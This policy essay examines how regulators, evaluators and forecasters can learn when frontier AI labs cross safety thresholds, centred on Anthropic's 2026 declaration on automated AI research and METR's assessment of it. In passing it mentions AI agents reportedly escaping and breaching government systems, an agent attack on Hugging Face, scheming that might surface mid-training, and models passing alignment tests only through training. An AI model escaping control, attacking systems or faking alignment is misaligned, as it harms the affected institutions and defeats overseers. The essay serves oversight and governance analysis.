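Labs chose to release most of this information, sometimes after pressure from journalists or outside researchers. They were publishing system cards years before SB 53 existed, and Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own policy. SB 53 made part of this practice mandatory and set a deadline for it. The public has learned nothing from the confidential summaries of internal risk that labs send to California officials under the law, though the officials may have learned a great deal.

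California's investigation of OpenAI is the clearest example of compulsion revealing something new. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 28 incidents, one more than Xinhua's figure. If the state is right that there were at least 80, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third. It may have classified some of the rest as trivial or repetitive, as it did with the German wiki. The state got the higher number by investigating after an attack, which is a slow and expensive way to learn about incidents.

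### What happened when clinical trials had to report

Medicine has a much longer record of compulsory reporting, and researchers have measured how well it works. A US law passed in 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to register each trial publicly within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Sponsors must normally post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A sponsor that ignores a formal notice can be fined up to $10,000 a day, a limit that has since risen with inflation.

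DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Sponsors had reported results for 64% of them, but only 41% on time. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018. When the paper came out, the regulator had not fined any sponsor for missing the deadline.

Companies reported trial results more often than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did so more often than those with few. The pattern was even stronger in Europe. Goldacre and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, found results for 68% of commercial trials that were due and 11% of non-commercial ones. Large companies have staff to handle the paperwork. Frontier labs are rich and few, so they should find it easier to comply than a university hospital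 does, and a regulator should find it easier to follow up with them.

Even with patchy compliance, the law got sponsors to report information they had left out of their voluntary publications. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov and Published in Journals* (Riveros et al., 2013) compared 202 trials that had results in both places. Reporting of serious adverse events was complete for 99% of the trials on the website and 63% in the journals. The website's form requires a section on harms, whereas researchers writing an article decide how much space to give them. SB 53's summaries are more like the journal articles, since each lab chooses what its assessment covers.

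Registration is probably the most useful part of the system for AI. It shows outsiders that a trial has started and when its results are due, so they can count the missing results and name the sponsors. This removes much of the uncertainty that Dye described, because outsiders can tell a sponsor that hasn't reported its results from one that never ran a trial. The deadline also runs from the end of data collection, not from when the sponsor notices something alarming.

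Nobody can calculate a similar compliance rate for dangerous-capability tests, because labs don't publicly register the models they are training or the tests they plan to run. The EU's AI Act could partly fill this gap. It requires companies to notify the European Commission when a model passes the computing limit, and it requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to confidentiality. If that list named models as soon as they passed the limit, outsiders could see which of them still had no published test results.

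## What happened when Anthropic declared a threshold met in 2026?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven research. It had already published a risk report, a system card and two earlier share-offering documents on the subject, and METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company. The case therefore shows what outsiders learned at each stage and what only insiders knew.

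### What the threshold measures

Anthropic used the second of its policy's two routes to the threshold, the one about the pace of AI progress. The pace has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the old rate. Zinner sets out the conditions:

- The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.
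- It must be plausible that automating research explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.

The policy's wording is "observe or expect," so it can apply to a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet seen in its data.

The policy also warns that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the first is much harder. AI models improve partly because labs use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so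 thinking and typing twice as fast doesn't let them find twice as many good methods.

In her simplest model, researchers' time and computing power for experiments matter equally. Speeding up researchers by a factor of *L* then speeds up the improvement of methods by √*L*. If better methods and bigger training runs had each contributed half of past progress, the new pace would be:

Pace = (1 + √*L*) / 2

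| Speed-up of researchers (*L*) | Speed-up in finding better methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

On these assumptions, researchers have to be nine times faster for the overall pace to double. Cotra allows for other assumptions and gives a range of about four to nine times. She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining a doubled pace for several months might require researchers to be around ten times faster.

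Nobody knows how much faster staff must work to double the pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 40 times faster, and Redwood Research's was five. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls from October in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A true 12-fold speed-up would be far more than enough to double the pace by Redwood's estimate, but well short of enough by Anthropic's. So even a perfect survey of productivity couldn't have settled whether the company had met the threshold.

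### August: "less than a factor of 2"

In May, METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. In November, Anthropic declared that such an acceleration had occurred.

The next risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, came out on August 14. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had maxed out its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that staff added to the company's products and systems.

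Anthropic wrote in the public version that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing.

The private version of the report was less reassuring than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

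Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been just as accurate if the figure had been 1.1. A reader who took the statement to mean anything between 1 and 2 would have guessed about 1.5 and thought the threshold was still some way off. Outsiders learned about the 1.97 only when METR published its review, 83 days after the risk report.

In that review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR still found a crossing by July 15 plausible, while most of the researchers leaned towards No. Both views make sense, because the best figure was so close to the threshold and came from a single indicator. If there was a crossing by July 15, the public heard about it at least 118 days late.

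### November 5: METR's estimate from inside

METR published a broader assessment the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

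Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, and METR was unsure how far it applies to messier work. AP (2026) led its story that day with the middle figure, "around twice as quickly".

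The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
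| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement, using private evidence too | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

If you treat the 95% interval as a probability distribution centered on 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the pace had more than doubled. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Changing the difficulty assumptions can move the estimate to anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

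METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would be a good reason to distrust the 1.9.

METR compared the new pace with the pace over a 19-month stretch, but the policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's *fastest* extended period of progress before AI contributed much. If that period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the benchmark estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period as one reason the true acceleration might be lower.

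### How much of the speed-up was due to AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. That can still meet the policy's threshold, which requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

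In interviews with METR, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR was confident it could rule out one explanation, faster growth in training compute. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

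### Three filings in 15 days

While METR finished its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on October 26 and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. Anthropic declared the threshold met in a second amendment on November 10. Zinner compared the relevant passage in all three filings.

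| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

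In the last filing, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The system card from the day before is compatible with the declaration because it covers only one model. Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to able to replace all the company's research staff, which is the other way to meet the policy's threshold.

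It isn't clear what changed between November 2 and November 10. Anthropic had already cited its expectations for future models in the first amendment, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company may have produced a new forecast in those eight days, or its managers may have decided that "imminently" was no longer strong enough. METR's assessment came out in between, but Anthropic must have read the text earlier to redact it.

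Both statements were easy to miss. The first amendment mainly added a quarter of financial results, including $17.0 billion of revenue, and the warning was among the risk factors. Two days after the declaration, Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A forecaster who watched only the pages where the company normally reports on safety would have missed the declaration.

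Investors had reason to read the declaration as good news as well as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the company's core business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals if this plan failed. Meeting the threshold suggests the plan is working. This possible benefit weakens the assumption that a lab will always want to delay a declaration, although securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to disclose.

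### What outsiders had expected

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's main benchmark estimate was 1.9. That is a 90% increase over the old pace, three to six times the 15% to 30% increase Greenblatt forecast. METR's estimate of 1.4 was only slightly above the top of Greenblatt's range, and counting only AI's share of the increase would narrow the gap further.

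Other outsiders had tried to work from the productivity figures that Anthropic released. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues disputed, took the eightfold figure and assumed that each line was as good as before. Every economic model in the analysis then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

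"More than doubled" and Greenblatt's 1.15 to 1.3 may agree, although the first sounds much larger. In the simple model above, making researchers twice as fast raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.2, which is near the middle of Greenblatt's range.

In April, Redwood Research had called it "very unlikely" that AI was speeding up the work of Anthropic's staff fourfold. Under its strict definition, AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour worked, in meetings and writing as well as coding. This judgment may have been right in April but out of date by October. The October polls don't show that it was wrong, because people voting with an emoji probably weren't thinking of such a demanding definition.

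Anthropic had also published clues during the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a card for one of the smaller Haiku models. He was surprised that METR's finding surprised so many people, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. He thought that people inside the labs had been saying for some time that things were moving fast, and that outsiders should have believed them. That is easier to say in hindsight. Outsiders had good reason to discount what lab executives said, because executives have products and shares to sell, though perhaps they discounted it too much.

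All of these estimate speed rather than the probability that Anthropic would make a declaration by a given date, so they can't receive a Brier score. The question FutureSearch later forecast wouldn't have tested predictions of this declaration either, since it was about a model rather than the company. A forecaster could have predicted the pace exactly and still missed the declaration by expecting Anthropic to wait until it had observed the doubling.

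Cotra came closest to predicting the declaration. On November 6, four days before the second amendment, she wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, so she relied on the public report and Anthropic's policy. By then Anthropic had told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, which made the forecast much easier than it would have been in August.

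### What private access added

Much of the private evidence that METR could publish was benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The scores for newer internal models made that much harder to believe, and a lasting change in the trend looked more likely.

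METR also learned when each internal model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A model can start speeding up research as soon as staff can use it, so outsiders who date progress by public releases date it too late, and their data omits models that are never released.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, suggested that the jump to Mythos Preview might be temporary if Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of compute to train it. Outside analysts couldn't test this because there were no reliable public estimates of training compute for recent models. METR could look at Anthropic's own records and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

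METR still had less access than Anthropic's staff. It did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question.

One member of the team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. These disclosures make the assessment more credible, but they also show how hard it is to find reviewers who understand a frontier lab and have no connection to it.

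### What the redactions kept from readers

Because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, readers can check only part of the case that the company met its threshold:

| Part of the case | What readers can see | What METR could not share |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has doubled | Benchmark trends and their uncertainty | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in methods |
| AI explains a substantial part | METR's guess of about 80% and some comments from interviews | Much of its reasoning |
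| Acceleration will continue | The statement that METR found no clear bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks |
| Anthropic expects a doubling | The declaration | Forecasts of how future models will score |

The last row is the most serious gap, because Anthropic based its declaration on those expectations. It didn't name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to check whether the company declared too early or too late.

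Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that rivals could use the details to speed up their own research and that the information had commercial value. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

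The reason is convincing for some of the material. If Anthropic had found which part of training was slowing its progress and how to fix it, publishing that would save a competitor months of work, and faster competitors could make everyone less safe. The reason is less convincing for the forecasts. Rivals already know that Anthropic expects its progress to double. Adding a range for how much further the pace might rise over the next year would do little to help rivals catch up, and it would help outsiders a great deal.

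Publishing everything might not have ended the argument, though. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Outsiders would probably still have disagreed, but they would have had better grounds for it and might have spotted a mistake.

The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supported the idea, and said lawmakers should want to see the full report and learn what else the company and its chief executive know and really think about the subject. A committee could read the evidence in private, which would address most of the concern about rivals. The committee would need staff or advisers who could interpret the evidence. If the hearings stayed closed, the public would have to trust Congress's judgement as well as METR's.

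### After the declaration

Anthropic wrote in the November 10 filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner describes the plan that Anthropic's policy already contains for this point. The company aims for an "eyes on everything" state, where it records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models are aligned, and better internal tests for ways around their safeguards.

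The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Later in November, its chief executive disclosed that the company had put off training its next model until January.

METR returned to the subject on November 20, this time with evidence from public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has the same measurement problem because its models increasingly max out its internal benchmarks. When two models both get nearly everything right, the scores can't show how much better the newer one is, so Anthropic will have to rely even more on the kind of private evidence it redacted in November.

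## Can markets, panels and disclosure be combined?

METR's assessment of Anthropic combined expert judgment with voluntary disclosure. Experts saw evidence that an outside panel could not have obtained, and Anthropic let them publish an estimate that no law required. Several other combinations are possible, and labs and researchers have tried parts of most of them, though usually without the safeguards that would make the results easy to trust.

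### Forecasting figures that labs have to publish

AI Digest's survey suggested that outsiders are fairly good at forecasting public numbers if they start from current ones. A law could therefore make labs publish a few standard figures on fixed dates, and outsiders could forecast the next ones.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the consequences. Some are simple, such as the number of researchers or the share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of people. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

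A regulator would first set the definitions and dates. Forecasters would then give their probabilities, and the labs would report their figures. Those figures would resolve the questions, so no one would have to argue about how to interpret hedged announcements.

A lab could still manipulate the accounting, though detailed accounting rules would make this harder. Suppose it spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on research staff, so computing is 80% of the total. If it leaves $1 billion of share awards out of staff costs, the figure rises to 89%. If it instead charges $3 billion of the computing to its products, the figure falls to 71%.

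Interpreting the figures is harder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish several measures like these, but neither company has proposed a level at which any of them would trigger limits. A forecaster could correctly predict that computing will reach 90% of spending and learn nothing about whether a model is dangerous.

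Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a form of disclosure closer to a threshold question in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). A lab would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, without revealing how it achieved that capability. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement and keep the lab anonymous.

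Unlike California's public reports, this rule would cover models that a lab hasn't released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them. Their report for the safety group Apollo Research, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, calls this a key source of both benefits and risks.

A lab could delay an announcement by rewriting its safety plan, and anonymity wouldn't hide much with only a handful of frontier labs. The go-between also has to be independent. The US government's current AI safety centre is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff are reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

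So far people have tried only a voluntary version of this design. METR publishes its time horizon by choice, and Manifold's traders forecast it. Forecasters would also benefit from knowing when tests are due. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) includes a useful item on which groups will test a model and how many weeks they will have.

### An evaluator who publishes a probability

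If the evidence has to stay secret, someone who has seen it can still publish a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this, in which independent auditors would get access to a model's internals, training records and staff. They would publish a summary or redacted report and give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

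Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, and a level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend level 2 as the next goal for the leading labs and say that levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

The auditor could help forecasters by publishing one probability before seeing the private evidence and another afterwards. Suppose the auditor's probability that a model has crossed a threshold rises from 20% to 60%. The odds go from 0.25 to 1.5, so the private evidence multiplied them by six. A reader who started at 5% can multiply their odds by six and arrive at 24%. This assumes the reader would have interpreted the evidence as the auditor did, but it lets people with very different views of AI use the same audit.

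A number also leaves the lab little to redact, and is clearer than METR's word "plausible", which could mean 20% or 60%.

Evaluators have tried every part of this combination except giving a probability. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators.

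The easiest way for a lab to game an audit is to choose the auditor. If five honest evaluators would give estimates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, a lab that wants a low number can hire the one who would say 20%. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed a rating and assignment system to prevent this. Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has raised the idea that companies could pay auditors but not select them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

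A lab can also limit what the evaluator sees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. MINT Research notes that when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, the scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs because signs of scheming might appear partway through and disappear before anyone tests the final model.

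Labs can also edit what outside evaluators publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details but lets reviewers say when the cuts were large.

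A coalition of evaluators that includes METR and AVERI has asked for stronger terms. Its letter called for freedom to publish, access to the company's board, protection from retaliation, and evaluators with different perspectives at each lab, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the effective altruism movement, so including different perspectives could matter for public trust.

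Cotra, giving a personal view, doubts that verdicts like these are enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". Labs don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that evaluations have ended up helping the AI companies.

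*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, written for a world with a US–China agreement on AI, would instead make nearly all frontier research public, so that anyone could check safety arguments for mistakes. It guesses that about 67% of algorithmic secrets would leak under the plan, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and only redacted reports came out. If that's roughly right, redaction protects much less than labs hope, because researchers carry ideas out in their heads. But the plan calls these figures very rough and notes that its writers aren't security experts.

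Cotra's objection is strong when evaluators give their verdict as a paragraph of prose. It would be weaker if they published probabilities for years and someone scored them, because readers could then check the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence. Evaluators can often publish their methods too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks them to explain what they measured, how, and why that suits the purpose.

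Technology may help with part of the secrecy problem. In summer 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. MINT Research reports that encryption added under 5% to the computing and that most of the cost was in legal agreements and code review. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, and Google's own services helped verify the setup. AVERI gave its findings to Google privately, so the public got no score.

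From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. These audits will check whether a lab followed its rules, which is a narrower question than how likely its model is to be dangerous.

### Publishing what the staff think

A lab's employees could answer a survey instead of betting. An outside organiser would write the questions and collect the answers, then publish the median and the number of people who responded. Managers would never see individual answers. An internal market could work in much the same way, with the organiser publishing the price.

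Labs have released some survey results, as Anthropic did in its February risk report, but they chose what to release and when. Chan and colleagues recommend regular surveys about AI use and productivity, which would at least make the answers comparable over time. Google, Ford and Koch ran internal prediction markets, but for their managers' use.

An open letter in July 2026 was a cruder signal. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories from companies building frontier models when it came out. The number later passed 1,300. IFP breaks the letter into three claims: that these companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to "pace" it is a good response. The signatures don't show how probable each signatory thought any of these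 claims was, and nobody counted the colleagues who read the letter and disagreed. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so his employees needed little courage to sign.

As on an expert panel, averaging can hide the forecasts of the people who know most. The organiser could publish a separate average for employees who have seen the test results, but it is hard to keep forecasts anonymous in a small group. Suppose the average forecast of 20 people is 30%, and after one of them leaves the company, the average of the other 19 is 28%. If nobody else changed their forecast, the person who left must have said 20 × 30 − 19 × 28 = 68%.

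Publishing rounded medians leaks less information. For yes-or-no questions, the organiser can also have each employee toss a coin in private. Employees who get heads answer honestly, and those who get tails toss again and say Yes for heads and No for tails. If the true share of Yes answers is *s*, the expected share in the survey is 0.25 + 0.5*s*, so a result of 40% implies that 30% really think Yes. No single answer reveals what an employee really thinks, but the sampling error roughly doubles.

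The lab's best opportunities to manipulate the survey come before anyone answers it. The lab could hold the survey a week before an alarming test, choose which teams to invite, or cancel the next round. The organiser should therefore control the dates and the invitation list, and announce any round that the lab blocks. Employees may also skew their answers to protect the value of their shares, and the organiser can do little about that.

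### Sealing a forecast for a year

A lab that doesn't want rivals or investors to see a good forecast yet could commit to it now and reveal it later. In 1610 Galileo similarly announced a discovery about Saturn as a jumble of letters, which he could later unscramble to prove he had been first.

A modern version would go like this:

1. The lab and an auditor agree on the questions and save a copy of the threshold definitions. They also name independent judges.
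2. The lab writes its probabilities in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function. This is a program that turns a file into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same code.
3. The auditor keeps the file and publishes the code and the date.
4. A year later, the auditor opens the file and publishes it, so anyone can check that it matches the code. The judges settle the questions and the auditor publishes the scores.

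The random string stops outsiders from guessing the probabilities. Three probabilities in whole percentages have only 101³, or 1,030,301, possible combinations. Without the string, outsiders who knew the file's format could try them all on a laptop in seconds.

In this invented example, a lab seals forecasts on whether its models will meet three thresholds within a year:

| Threshold | Sealed probability | Judges' answer | Brier score |
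|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Cyberattacks | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Automated AI research | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The average is 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, but we can learn very little about calibration from it. A perfectly calibrated lab making these forecasts would score 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 if the three events were independent.

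If the lab is calibrated, this set of answers had a 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 21.6% chance. If the lab knows nothing and each event really had a 50% chance, they had a 12.5% chance. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now be 63% sure that the lab is calibrated. Even if all three answers had matched what the lab thought more likely, that person should be only 80% sure.

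A serious test needs many more questions. Suppose a lab gives every event an 80% probability, but only 60% of them happen. An auditor would need about 36 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, which would take twelve years at three questions a year.

Pooling forecasts from several labs helps less than the number of forecasts suggests. Five labs forecasting three thresholds every quarter would produce 60 answers a year. But one breakthrough could push several labs over the same threshold, so their errors could be correlated. If the correlation were just 0.2, the 60 answers would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Adding forecasts of many different test scores would be better, and would also show how far off the forecasts were.

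A lab could cheat in several ways. It could seal eight files covering every combination of Yes and No answers to three questions, then open only the one that proved correct, so the auditor must accept exactly one file. It could also ask itself easy questions and answer 1% to all of them, so the auditor should choose the questions. The lab's own declarations must not settle the questions either, because the lab could then declare outcomes that match its forecasts.

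Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle. If a lab seals a 90% forecast but tells investors only that a crossing "may" happen, the file could become evidence against it. A cautious lab might therefore seal a forecast of 50% for every question. Even if the lab seals honest forecasts, the public gets the warning a year late unless the auditor is allowed to open the file early when a probability passes an agreed level.

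The EU's code of practice already includes part of this design, because signatories send the AI Office estimates of when they will exceed their current highest risk tier. If the office keeps each dated version, it could score the estimates later. If Anthropic had sealed a forecast in August 2026, opening it would show how likely the company thought a crossing was when it published its risk report.

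### Letting staff disagree with the published figure

Some employees will think the probability their lab publishes is wrong. Anyone who had seen the unredacted evidence could have two weeks after publication to send an outside auditor a different probability, with reasons. The auditor would confirm that the person had access to the evidence, remove identifying details and let the lab correct factual errors. It would then publish the number of dissents and their median probability next to the lab's.

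Kokotajlo and Ball proposed whistleblower protections based on the final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A 2025 Anthropic proposal would have labs describe how employees can raise concerns about the safety framework and what protects them from retaliation. A published count of dissents would be more useful to forecasters than a private complaint.

Anthropic has come close to this once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models was very low but not fully negligible. The company published it with two reviews, one by two other employees and one by METR. This shows that a lab can publish a second opinion, but the two employees signed their review, so the exercise didn't test whether a nervous junior researcher would speak up.

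A few dissents wouldn't mean much on their own. Suppose 200 people see the evidence, and each has a 1% chance of objecting even when the figure is right. There is an 87% chance that at least one will object, so a report that "some staff disagree" is close to worthless as evidence that the figure is wrong. Eight or more objections would be much stronger evidence, because that many would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

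A lab could keep the number of objections down by showing the evidence to fewer people, so the auditor should also publish how many had access. Employees could abuse the channel too. Someone with a grudge could organise friends to object, and someone who had bet on a market could object to move the price. Requiring reasons makes both harder, but it also makes objectors easier to identify. California's whistleblower rules wouldn't protect most of them, so the lab would have to give written permission.

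### How the methods compare

The ratings below are judgements about a question on an unreleased model, such as whether it has crossed a weapons threshold.

| Method | Incentive to be truthful | Speed | Protection of secrets | Resistance to gaming | Legality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Strong for traders, unless they can influence the answer | Minutes, once an insider trades | Poor | Poor if thin | Insiders risk dismissal and prosecution | Subsidy of $2,300 to over $300,000 per question in the earlier example |
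| Expert panel | Moderate, as prizes are small next to lab shares | Weeks | Good, but only because insiders say little | Moderate | Legal, but confidentiality agreements bind staff | About $2,000 a year per expert at LEAP |
| Required disclosure | Moderate, backed by fines | Days to months, or never for some internal models | Good, with redactions | Moderate, as labs choose what to assess | In force in California and the EU | Moderate, mostly for labs and regulators |
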